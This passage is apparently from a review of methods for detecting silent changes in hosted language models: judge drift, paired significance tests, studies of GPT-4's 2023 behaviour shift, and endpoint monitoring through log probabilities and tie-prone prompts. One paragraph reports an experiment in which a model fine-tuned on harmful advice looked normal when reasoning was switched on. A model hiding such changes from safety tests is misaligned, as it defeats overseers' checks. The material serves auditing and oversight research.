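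A change to the judge's instructions can matter as much as new weights. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had a fixed version of GPT-4.1 compare two models' saved answers to 500 prompts, using eight sets of instructions. Some verdicts changed even when Yorke repeated an identical run at temperature zero. Instructions that put accuracy first changed the outcome on a further 6.7% of the prompts. These changes nearly cancelled out and the total score barely moved, so a stable total is poor evidence that the judge's verdicts are stable.

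When a product's score falls, its developers need to know whether the product or the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes the two using anchors, which are saved answers that people have already scored. The current judge regularly rescores some of them. Since the answers and the human scores stay fixed, the average gap between the judge's scores and the human scores can change only if the judge does.

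Developers check such a gap constantly, and every repeat of an ordinary test adds to the risk of a false alarm. In Li's experiments, a standard test repeated after every new score raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the gap has changed. If it hasn't, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance that an initial stake of 1 ever grows to 20 is at most 1 in 20. A large gain at any point is therefore good evidence of a real change.

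Li imitated a silent update by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge partway through a stream of 1,200 answers. The new judge was slightly more lenient, by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every five answers, the method detected the change in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 answers. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 answers, it detected the change in only 4 runs. Using too few anchors can also lead developers to mistake a change in the judge for a change in the product. When Li made the judge artificially harsher and used the smaller set, the method attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs, because the falling scores triggered the product's alarm before the anchors revealed the change in the judge.

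Simpler checks can work when developers know the date of the change. In Sunkavalli's data, having both versions grade the same 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five changes. The fifth, a 19-point change, took about 100 essays. Adjusting each version to match human scores on 100 essays removed the false 133-point drop almost entirely, but the two judges still disagreed about individual essays, so they weren't interchangeable.

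Anchors work only while their human scores remain a valid standard, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that such scores can become dated. If developers replace old anchors with new ones, and the people scoring them now expect more, an unchanged judge will suddenly look too lenient. Developers could measure how far the human standard has moved by asking the same people to also score some of the old answers.

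## Studies that repeat the same test on later versions

To find out whether a model has changed, researchers ask it the old questions again and score the new answers by the old rules. Rescoring the old answers can instead reveal a change in the judges. Some studies compare two snapshots that the provider offers under different names, which measures what an update changed. Others send the questions to the same name on two dates. Only the second design can reveal a silent change, because users can already tell from different names that the models may differ.

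### Pairing the questions

The questions, prompts, settings and scoring have to stay the same on both dates. Researchers should also ask each question several times, because a model's answers vary even when the model doesn't change. In *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam*, GPT-3.5 took the same 335-question exam five times and always scored between 60% and 62%, but 21% to 33% of its responses changed from one attempt to the next. If a quarter of the responses changed between a single run in spring and another in autumn, that would therefore not be evidence of a new model.

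The next step is to compare the two versions question by question. In the simplest case, with one answer per question on each date, let *b* be the number of questions that only the old version got right, *c* the number that only the new version got right, and *n* the total. Then

change in accuracy = (c − b) / n,

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

If accuracy on a 1,000-question test falls from 80% to 78% and a researcher treats the two runs as unrelated samples, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 percentage points, so the drop could easily be chance. A paired analysis compares the two versions question by question. If the new version misses 40 questions that the old one answered correctly and correctly answers 20 that the old one missed, the paired standard error is only 0.8 points, and the same drop is hard to explain by chance. Pairing helps because most questions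 are easy for both versions or hard for both, and these add no noise to the comparison.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends first running such a test on a model that hasn't changed. Any difference between two independent sets of its answers is a measure of the noise. Several rewordings of one question should count as one question in the statistics, because their answers tend to change together. A study that finds no change should also state how large a change it could have missed. None of the five earlier studies of behaviour over time that Kaplan reviews states this.

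### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known repeated test is by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave the same prompts to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, at a temperature of 0.1. The revised paper, from October 2023, covers eight tasks:

| Task (number of questions) | What the score counts | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June |
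|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite number (1,000) | correct answers | 84.0% → 51.1% | 49.6% → 76.2% |
| Counting "happy numbers" (500) | correct answers | 83.6% → 35.2% | 30.6% → 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions (100) | direct answers | 21.0% → 5.0% | 2.0% → 8.0% |
| Opinion survey (1,506) | questions answered | 97.6% → 23.4% | 94.3% → 96.7% |
| Research questions, using search software (7,405) | exact matches | 1.2% → 37.8% | 22.8% → 14.0% |
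| Short programs (50) | directly executable code | 52.0% → 10.0% | 22.0% → 2.0% |
| US medical exam (340) | correct answers | 86.6% → 82.1% | 54.3% → 54.7% |
| Visual puzzles (467) | exact matches | 24.6% → 27.2% | 10.9% → 14.3% |

Most of these differences are far too large to be due to chance. On the opinion survey, two runs of the March GPT-3.5 snapshot differed on 2.8% of answers, and two runs of the June snapshot differed on 7.0%, but the March and June snapshots differed on 27%.

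LMSYS later rated the same two GPT-4 snapshots separately on Chatbot Arena. OpenAI offered both under different names, so the study shows the effect of a named update, not a silent one. But it also shows what could happen to a programmer who kept using the gpt-4 alias after OpenAI moved it to the newer snapshot in June.

In the first version of the paper, from July 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported a larger drop in GPT-4's accuracy at identifying primes, from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less intelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. Most answers that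 seemed to work through the problem listed the possible divisors without dividing by them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were guessing and that only the usual guess had changed.

They also objected to the programming test, which checked whether an answer would run exactly as written but not whether the code was correct. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code so that it would display neatly in a chat window, and the answer would not run with those marks included.

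Chen, Zaharia and Zou addressed both points in the revision. They added 500 composite numbers, which reduced the fall from 95 percentage points to 33. In their breakdown of the answers, the June version called almost 99% of all the numbers composite. The March version was right about 98% of the primes and 70% of the composites, so it did better than guessing "prime" every time. The two tests probably gave different results because the teams chose their composites differently. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew theirs at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 95% of the composites in that range have a prime factor below 30. Narayanan and Kapoor left out all numbers with such small factors. The March version may have caught many easy composites and missed the hard ones.

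The March version's score also depended heavily on the phrase "think step by step" in the prompt, which raised it from 59.6% to 84.0%. The phrase barely changed the June version's score, from 51.0% to 51.1%, because that version ignored the request and replied with about four characters on average. Anyone who had built a product around the phrase lost that gain in June, even if the newer model could have done the same work with a different prompt.

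The revision rescored the programs after removing the text around the code. The June version's score rose from 10% to 70%, while the March version's stayed at 52%. The test had only 50 problems, so the June version's lead could be due to chance, but the results give no sign that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

Zaharia confirmed to Narayanan and Kapoor that the study was not an accusation that OpenAI had degraded the model on purpose. In *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou told Scientific American that it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether either model was getting better or worse.

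### Capability, default behaviour and compatibility

Narayanan and Kapoor's main point was that a model can have a capability without displaying it in response to a particular prompt. They argued that a model gets its capabilities from pre-training, which takes months and which companies don't repeat for an existing model. Fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows, happens regularly and can change how the model responds. They therefore expected an updated model's capabilities to stay much the same while its behaviour varied. This is reasonable for an update that only fine-tunes the old model, but it doesn't cover an alias that moves to a newly pre-trained model, or a fault in the serving stack that corrupts the output.

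A model's score can fall without any loss of capability. For example, a company might ask a model 200 arithmetic questions with the instruction "Reply with the number" and use software that accepts only a bare number. The old version gets 160 right and always sends a bare number. The new version gets the same 160 right, but in 30% of its replies it writes a sentence such as "The answer is 42." The software rejects those replies, including 48 of the correct ones, so the score falls from 160 to 112.

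| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that contain the right number | 80% | 80% |
| Replies that consist of a bare number | 100% | 70% |
| Right answers that the software accepts | 80% | 56% |

The first row comes closest to measuring capability, meaning what the model can do when the prompt suits it. The second row measures default behaviour, or how the model responds to the prompt as written. The last row measures compatibility, or how well the new version works with existing prompts and software. A paired test on the last row would find a drop of 24 points with a standard error of 3, which is highly statistically significant but doesn't show whether the model got worse at arithmetic. If the company changed the instruction to "Write only the number, with no other words" and the score returned to 80%, it would know that the model had been capable of the arithmetic all along.

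An update can also make a model work better with existing software. Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave GPT-4 research questions through LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications, and the share of its answers that matched the expected ones rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In one case, the March version found the right answer but didn't put it in the format LangChain required, which caused an error. On another task, which asked for a yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4 followed the instruction 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, because the June version capitalised the first letter of the answer.

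In October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor summed up their findings by saying that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same capability. They didn't consider this a trivial problem. Finding prompts that suit an application takes a lot of work, and software that customers already use may break when the underlying model responds differently.

### What an update breaks

Later studies have measured this damage directly, mostly by comparing named versions. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested three dated snapshots of GPT-4o, from May, August and November 2024, and three successive versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. It checked whether their answers met certain requirements, both when the prompt stated them and when it didn't. Most updates left the results stable or improved them, but 22.9% of the cases got worse. When the prompt didn't state the requirement, the rate of meeting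 it fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of requirements, almost twice the share for stated requirements. For example, the August snapshot of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May one to produce text that was easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it. Whether a model meets an unstated requirement depends entirely on its default behaviour, which may change in the next version.

Researchers often count such losses as negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong. In the arithmetic example, the rate would be 48 out of 160, or 30%, even though the model lost no capability, so the rate depends on the prompt and the scoring as well as the model.

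*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested how well models judge whether documents are relevant to a search, replacing each model with a newer one without changing the prompt. With one widely used prompt, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the assessments that had been correct. Going back from 3.1 to 3 lost 21.8%, so the upgrade was clearly worth having. With a second prompt, the losses were much higher for nearly every family of models. The paper's term for any such loss is a loss of "prior capability", but if the size of the loss depends so much on the prompt's wording, at least some of it must be a loss of compatibility.

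Repairing the prompts takes time. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the software company Tursio moved its product to a newer model. Engineers run a set of tests on the new version, rewrite the prompts that fail, and repeat until all the tests pass. The first migration took a couple of months, and a more systematic procedure cut that to a couple of weeks. A company can plan this work when the provider announces a new snapshot. If the provider changes the model without notice, the engineers first have to work out why their product is failing.

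Average scores are a poor guide to which users an update will hurt. Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Model ChangeLists*, proposed that providers publish a list of the kinds of input on which each update improved or worsened the results. They used an algorithm to find groups of similar examples on which the old and new versions differed, and people then named the groups and checked them. The researchers also defined two overall figures. One is the average change in performance, μ. The other is the inconsistency, σ, which is the standard deviation of the change across examples. For answers that are simply right or wrong,

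σ² = (share of examples on which exactly one version is right) − μ².

Dividing σ by √n gives the paired standard error from earlier, so a larger σ makes the average less precise. A larger σ also means that the update affects users more unevenly.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested commercial services before and after six updates and found 63 groups of examples on which an update had made the results significantly worse. Between March and November 2022, OpenAI's GPT-3 improved on 21.2% of 4,470 questions and got worse on 14%, while its average score rose by less than four points on a 100-point scale. The two GPT-3 versions had different names, but the three image-tagging services in the study each kept the same product name from November 2020 to February 2022. Google's became slightly more accurate overall, but its accuracy at tagging people in black-and-white photographs fell by 17.7 points.

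Changes between generations of open-weight models can be even larger. *The Moving Target* (2026) made 40 comparisons between neighbouring generations on trustworthiness benchmarks. Scores moved up or down by an average of 8.0 points, compared with about 2.2 expected from chance alone. The newer generation did worse in 47.5% of the comparisons. These were all named releases, so the result shows a general risk of upgrading and isn't evidence of silent changes.

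### One name at two dates

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) report one of the clearest cases of a model changing under the same name. They tested gpt-5-chat-latest, an alias OpenAI offered so that programmers could evaluate the model in ChatGPT. Another AI model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. A dated snapshot of GPT-5 graded every reply for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. In mid-August 2025, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one. In early October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by about the same ratio.

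The study ran only one conversation per starting prompt on each date, so it didn't measure the noise directly. But the ratio changed roughly a hundredfold, while chatgpt-4o-latest, given the same test on both dates, stayed about the same. A change in the simulated user or the grader should have affected both models. OpenAI most likely moved the alias to a different model or changed how it served the old one. Users could tell from the word "latest" that this might happen, but not that the results of a safety test would reverse in under two months.

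Researchers also have to access the model the same way each time. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour when they tested GPT-4o through the API as when they tested it in the ChatGPT app. Someone who tested the app in August and the API in October could have mistaken that difference for the effect of an update.

An intermediary can cause a similar mistake. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI silently changed a dated snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, between May and June 2026. Liu used the model as a judge while a program learned which styles of answer the judge preferred, and measured how far preferences learned on one type of task affected another. The effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. Liu calls a silent update the only plausible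 explanation. However, the requests went through a third party's proxy, so Liu could not directly see which model answered them. When Liu repeated the test on 27 June through a different intermediary, the effect returned, at between 0.99 and 1.25. A fault or a substitution at the first proxy explains these results at least as well as OpenAI changing the snapshot and then changing it back.

The reasoning setting also has to stay the same, because it can change test results even if the weights don't change. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten named models on moral dilemmas with different amounts of reasoning. More reasoning changed how the form of a question biased the answers, but it didn't remove the bias. Huang compared models and settings rather than dates, but counts the test date, model version and settings as part of what a test measures.

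Reasoning can also hide a change in the weights. Kaplan trained versions of a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice with varying shares of subtly harmful advice. With reasoning switched on, the models' answers to questions about self-interest and harmful requests looked normal even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. When reasoning was switched off, the same models' answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A repeated safety test that uses only one setting could therefore miss a change in the weights, or show a change when only the amount of reasoning differs.

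### Repeated tests in medicine

Doctors have run many repeated tests, usually by typing exam questions into a chatbot. For *Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease* (2025), Ozturk, Ergul and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4 the same 102 questions about bowel disease on day 0, day 15 and day 180, during 2024. It answered 92.2% of the 51 true-or-false questions correctly on the first two dates and 98.0% on the last. Its accuracy on the 51 multiple-choice questions was 90.2%, then 92.2%, then 84.3%.

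The product name stayed the same, so this design could have revealed a silent change, but too few answers changed to show one. Between day 15 and day 180, the model went from right to wrong on seven multiple-choice questions and from wrong to right on three. If each of those ten changes was equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. Ozturk and colleagues describe the effects as negligible.

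*Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules and papillary thyroid cancer* tested three chatbots on 12 clinical scenarios in April 2024 and again in March 2025. Gemini changed seven of its answers, Copilot five and ChatGPT four, some for the better and some for the worse. The researchers know that the versions behind all three product names changed between the tests. But without repeated samples on each date, they can't tell how many of the 16 changes came from new versions and how many from ordinary variation.

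Other repeated tests find no change. *AI in respiratory care* asked six chatbots, including ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the same questions on seven days and found no trend in any of them. With 60 right-or-wrong questions a day, the standard error of one day's score for Gemini 3 is about 4 points, so the test would probably have missed a small change. The result is still useful evidence that large day-to-day swings aren't normal for these products.

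Anyone who combines such studies has to decide what counts as the same model. Zhang (2026) raises this issue in *Same Name, Moving Target*, a letter about a review of language models in mental health care. The review covered research published from November 2022 to March 2026, when "GPT-4" could mean any of several snapshots. Zhang cites the well-known fall in GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers, from 84% to 51%. In *Authors' Reply*, Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026) agree that one label can cover different models. They had recorded the version and test date wherever the original studies reported them, and they point out that reviews in health research nearly always combine treatments that differ somewhat between studies.

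### Ten weeks of weekly tests

A test on two dates can't show when a change happened or whether it lasted. In *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge*, Wiese (2026) gave three services the same 240 prompts every week for ten weeks. The prompts covered factual questions, reasoning, summaries, formatted output, code and safety. Three people scored the 7,200 answers from 0 to 5 without knowing which service had produced them. Wiese preregistered the analysis, including a change-point test on the average score.

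In Wiese's study, one service stayed stable and another improved steadily. The third, "Model C", got worse in week 6, and in week 7 the drop reached 0.85 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.68 to 1.02. Its answers to a fixed set of policy-related questions also became less consistent by week 7, but their consistency had mostly recovered by week 10. Chen and colleagues found that Arena's voters became harsher towards unchanged models, but this can't explain Wiese's result, because harsher raters would also have lowered the stable service's scores.

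The study's weak point is that Wiese doesn't name the services, so readers can't compare the dates with a provider's changelog or tell whether Model C was an alias or a supposedly fixed snapshot. The improvement in one service is also puzzling, since Wiese describes that service as an openly released model, and published weights don't change on their own. Its host may have moved to a newer release or changed the serving stack.

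Wiese doesn't try to explain the drop in Model C's scores, because without update logs from the provider any cause would be "purely speculative". The weekly scores show that the answers got worse and roughly when, but new weights, a different system prompt or a server fault could have produced the same curve. The method also takes a lot of work, since people have to score 720 answers a week. Tests that take less work can run every few hours because they only detect changes in the answers and don't measure their quality. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe one such test in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*.

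## Monitoring an endpoint for changes

People who rely on a hosted model can't count on the provider to tell them when it changes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine companies that sell access to their own models and credited only three with documenting changes in how an existing version behaves. Outsiders can check for changes by sending an endpoint the same prompts every few hours and testing whether the answers have shifted. This requires no human graders or answer key, and the prompts can be as short as one letter.

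### The two-sample test

Let P be the distribution of the answers that an endpoint gave last week, and Q the distribution of the answers it gives today. Nobody outside the company can observe either distribution directly, but anyone can draw samples from both by sending requests. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, state the question as a choice between two hypotheses:

H₀: P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every test prompt x and every answer y,

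H₁: P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x) for at least one prompt and answer.

The hypotheses cover only the test prompts, so an endpoint could pass and still have changed on some other kind of request.

The monitor also needs a statistic S, a number that gets larger as the two samples become more different. S is rarely zero even for an unchanged endpoint, because answers vary by chance. A permutation test uses the samples themselves to work out how large S can get by chance:

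1. Collect N answers at each of the two times and compute S.
2. Put all 2N answers in one pool, shuffle them, and deal them into two new groups of N.
3. Compute S for the shuffled groups.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times, say 1,000.
5. Take the share of shuffles in which S was at least as large as the real value. This share is the p-value. If it is below a chosen level, such as 1%, report a change.

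If the endpoint hasn't changed, the labels "last week" and "today" are arbitrary, so the real division of the answers is like any random shuffle. It should rank among the most extreme 1% of shuffles only about 1% of the time.

Suppose a monitor records the log probability of one token four times on Monday (−0.98, −1.00, −1.02 and −1.04) and four times on Tuesday (−1.06, −1.08, −1.10 and −1.12). The averages are −1.01 and −1.09, so S, the gap between them, is 0.08. There are 70 ways to split the eight numbers between the two days, four to each. Only the actual split and the same split with the days swapped give a gap as large as 0.08, so the p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%. The change is significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. With only four readings a day, the p-value can't fall below 2.9%, however large the change.

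### Comparing whole answers

Model Equality Testing needs nothing from the endpoint except text. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia in one of five languages. They collected an average of ten answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long, at temperature 1. To compare two answers to the same prompt, they counted the positions at which both had the same token. The statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

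S = (average similarity of two old answers) + (average similarity of two new answers) − 2 · (average similarity of an old and a new answer).

If two old answers match at 6 positions on average, two new answers also match at 6, and an old and a new answer match at 5, then S = 6 + 6 − 2 × 5 = 2. If nothing has changed, all three averages should be about equal and S should be close to zero.

Counting matches position by position works with few samples, but it misses some differences. For example, a model might answer "red car" half the time and "blue bus" the other half, while a later version answers "red bus" and "blue car" equally often. Each word is as common in its position as before, so S would be zero on average even though the two versions never give the same answer.

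In simulations, Gao and colleagues compared full-precision models with quantized versions and with versions that had a watermark, a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text. The test's power, meaning the chance that it detects a real change, had a median of 77.4% but varied a lot. For four Llama models rounded to 4 bits, it was between 93% and 100%. For 8-bit rounding, it was 100% on Llama 3.1 70B but only 8% on Llama 3.1 8B, barely above the false-alarm rate of 5%. The test was also weak at telling 32-bit from 16-bit precision. It was better at detecting fine-tuning. After 42 training steps on computer code, it detected the change more than half the time, even though the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

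In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served four of Meta's Llama models. Because Meta publishes the weights, they could run the models themselves and use the models' answers as the reference. They ran them at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision and counted an endpoint as different only if it differed from both. Eleven endpoints did: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Every endpoint from Together AI, Azure and Deepinfra passed. Liang, a coauthor, is a co-founder of Together AI. The paper discloses this and states that no tested company saw the results before publication. On the most expensive endpoint, a test cost between 14 and 93 cents, depending on the prompts.

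These results don't show how often endpoints change, because an endpoint that differed from Meta's weights in July 2024 may have differed since it opened. To find changes over time, a monitor has to take its reference sample from the same endpoint at an earlier date and repeat the test often. Each test takes 250 answers of 50 tokens, so frequent testing uses many tokens.

### Tracking log probabilities

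Chauvin and colleagues reduced the cost by asking for a single token. Their monitor sends the letter "x", requests one token of output, and records the log probabilities that come back with it. It ignores which token the model picked. Endpoints report log probabilities only for the likeliest 5 to 20 tokens, so the list can differ slightly between requests. When a token is missing from a response, the monitor gives it the lowest value in that response, since its true value can't be higher. It then averages each token's log probability over the requests before and after, and computes

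S = (1/n) · Σ_i | ā_i(before) − ā_i(after) |,

where *ā_i* is the average for token *i* and *n* is the number of different tokens seen. A permutation test turns S into a p-value.

One token is enough because the log probabilities contain much more information than the token. Suppose an update raises the probability of the most likely token from 50% to 51%. Someone who saw only the chosen tokens would need about 39,000 answers before the update and as many after it to detect the change reliably. The reported log probability would rise from −0.693 to −0.673, which may be detectable with a handful of requests, depending on how much the values fluctuate.

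A meaningless prompt can reveal a change because training and quantization usually alter nearly all of a model's weights at once, which affects its output even on prompts unrelated to the purpose of the change. Chauvin and colleagues compared 16 prompts, and the longest, at 33 tokens, performed only about 1% better than a single-letter prompt.

The TinyChange benchmark measures how small a change each method can detect. It creates 58 altered versions of an open-weight model, from nearly identical to badly damaged. Some get 1 to 512 extra training steps on single conversations. Others have a fraction of their weights deleted, or random noise added to all of them. The researchers applied the benchmark to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. For each altered version, they ran 1,000 tests against the original, and they also tested each original against itself.

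Each method's score is its AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen test of a changed model gives a larger S than a randomly chosen test of an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Prompts | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 1 | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
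| Accuracy on algebra questions | 100 | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The algebra questions come from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for AI models. Their interval overlaps with the one for log-probability tracking, so the evidence for a difference in overall accuracy is modest, but the costs differ by a factor of more than two thousand. All three costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and correspond to one answer per prompt per hour. Every test in the benchmark used ten answers per prompt on each side, so a monitor on this budget would need ten hours after a change to match the AUC in the table.

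Log-probability tracking had its clearest advantage on very small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of a thousandth of a model's weights, while the algebra questions required the deletion of about a sixteenth and Model Equality Testing required half. Log-probability tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods struggled with LoRA, a cheaper kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added numbers instead of all the weights. In one of the models, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 1/3,000 as much as a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

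### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then sent a request every hour to each of 189 real endpoints from ten providers for more than four months, collecting over 1.7 million responses. Each hour they compared the last 24 responses with the 24 before them, so that both groups covered a full day. They reported a change only if S was greater than 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

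The second condition is strict. An S of 1.0 means the average token's log probability moved by 1, so its probability rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. The field study therefore tested for much larger changes than the method can detect on TinyChange, and would have missed many small ones.

It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. "Endpoint-years" here adds up the time for which the researchers watched each endpoint:

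| Provider | Changes | Endpoint-years | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoints watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 14 |
| Lambda | 6 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 18 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 4 |
| Nebius | 7 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 36 |
| Chutes | 11 | 13.0 | 0.8 | 71 |
| xAI | 1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 6.9 | 0 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
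| All | 37 | 42.8 | 0.86 | 189 |

On average, an endpoint had a large change about every 14 months. The ranking of the providers is less certain. If changes occur independently, Fireworks' nine changes in 4.1 years are compatible with a true rate of 1.0 to 4.2 a year, and the absence of changes at OpenAI is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.4 a year. The changes also weren't all separate events, since two of the 37 appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model.

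Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Published weights can't change on their own, but several companies can host the same open model, each with its own software, chips and number precision. The table suggests that the rate of change depends heavily on the kind of provider. OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek, which serve models they developed, had one change between them in 9.8 endpoint-years. The other seven companies, which mainly host other developers' models, had 36 in 33.0 endpoint-years, about ten times the rate.

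Monitoring detected no change in OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06 endpoint between June and December 2025. Liu suspected this same snapshot of changing the following year. The 2025 result doesn't rule that out, but it shows that the endpoint can stay stable for months.

In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers whether earlier suspected changes were real and what had happened. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed a specific change, and the researchers have no independent way to check how many of the 37 were real.

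The method's main limitation is that it needs log probabilities, which many endpoints don't return. Chauvin and colleagues sent requests to every endpoint on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Of the 710 endpoints that responded correctly, only 164 (23%) returned log probabilities. Providers can also make this monitoring harder without meaning to. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when users reached them through OpenRouter, though one-token requests still worked on OpenAI's own API. A monitor that checks only the first token can also miss a change that affects only later ones, such as a setting that makes the model stop sooner.

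### Prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method for endpoints that return only text. It relies on "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are tied, or very nearly tied, as the most likely next token.

The temperature formula explains why these prompts are so sensitive. If two tokens have equal scores, the model picks each half the time at any temperature above zero. If an update then raises the first token's score by 0.05, its share at temperature 1 rises from 50% to 51%, which would take tens of thousands of answers to notice. At temperature 0.01, the formula divides the 0.05 by 0.01, and the share jumps to 99.3%, so a few answers are enough to see that the second token has nearly disappeared. If the first token had started with a clear lead, the same update would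 have had no visible effect at low temperature, because the model would already have been picking that token nearly every time. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change grows without limit on a border input and vanishes on any other prompt.

Computers round the scores of tokens, so two tokens can tie, which should almost never happen with exact real numbers. When two tokens have almost the same score, the small fluctuations that affect all hosted models can determine which one is chosen. To find prompts where this happens, the monitor sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then sends each selected prompt 50 more times to build a reference sample.

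To check for a change later, the monitor sends five border inputs three times each. Chauvin and colleagues measure how far the new token proportions are from the old ones, average this over the inputs, and report a change when the average exceeds a chosen threshold. The simplest rule would be to report a change whenever a token from the reference sample fails to appear, which they show is close to the best possible test for two tied tokens, given enough samples. With only three samples, an unchanged input with an even split gives the same token all three times in a quarter of checks, so across five such inputs the rule would raise a false alarm in 76% of checks.

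On a larger set of TinyChange tests with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best text-only alternative, a version of Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year.

Border inputs were common. On 131 inexpensive endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, the researchers found at least one on 73% after trying 1,000 prompts and on 76% after 2,000. The share rose to 78% when they included endpoints that return text only after some reasoning. Two endpoints on Amazon's cloud hid all of the model's reasoning, so the monitor couldn't see the model's first token. Hidden reasoning is a growing problem for all methods that depend on the first token, since many leading models now reason before they answer. The researchers left out endpoints that cost more than 50 cents per million tokens on average,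 so the results provide little evidence about the most expensive models.

In an earlier field test, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They reported a change when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. For a prompt that used to get two answers equally often, the distance reaches 0.5 when the endpoint starts giving only one of them. Eight endpoints met the condition for a change. One change is explained by Together AI's changelog, which records that on 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many weights. The changelog also records that Together had redirected DeepSeek-V3-0324 to DeepSeek-V3.1 six days earlier. Two of the other detected changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas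 Cloud, so those companies may have made the same replacement. The other five changes are unexplained.

Eight changes in 3.3 endpoint-years is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. With so few changes, the true rate could be from about 1 to 5. The two studies also covered different endpoints and months, and used different alarm rules. Together, they suggest that hosted open-weight models undergo a large change once every few months to once every year or slightly longer.

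B3IT's border inputs are specific to a model, so after a real change they usually stop being border inputs, and the monitor has to find new ones before it can detect the next change. Log-probability tracking doesn't have this drawback, though the search costs less than half a cent per endpoint.

### Behavioural fingerprints

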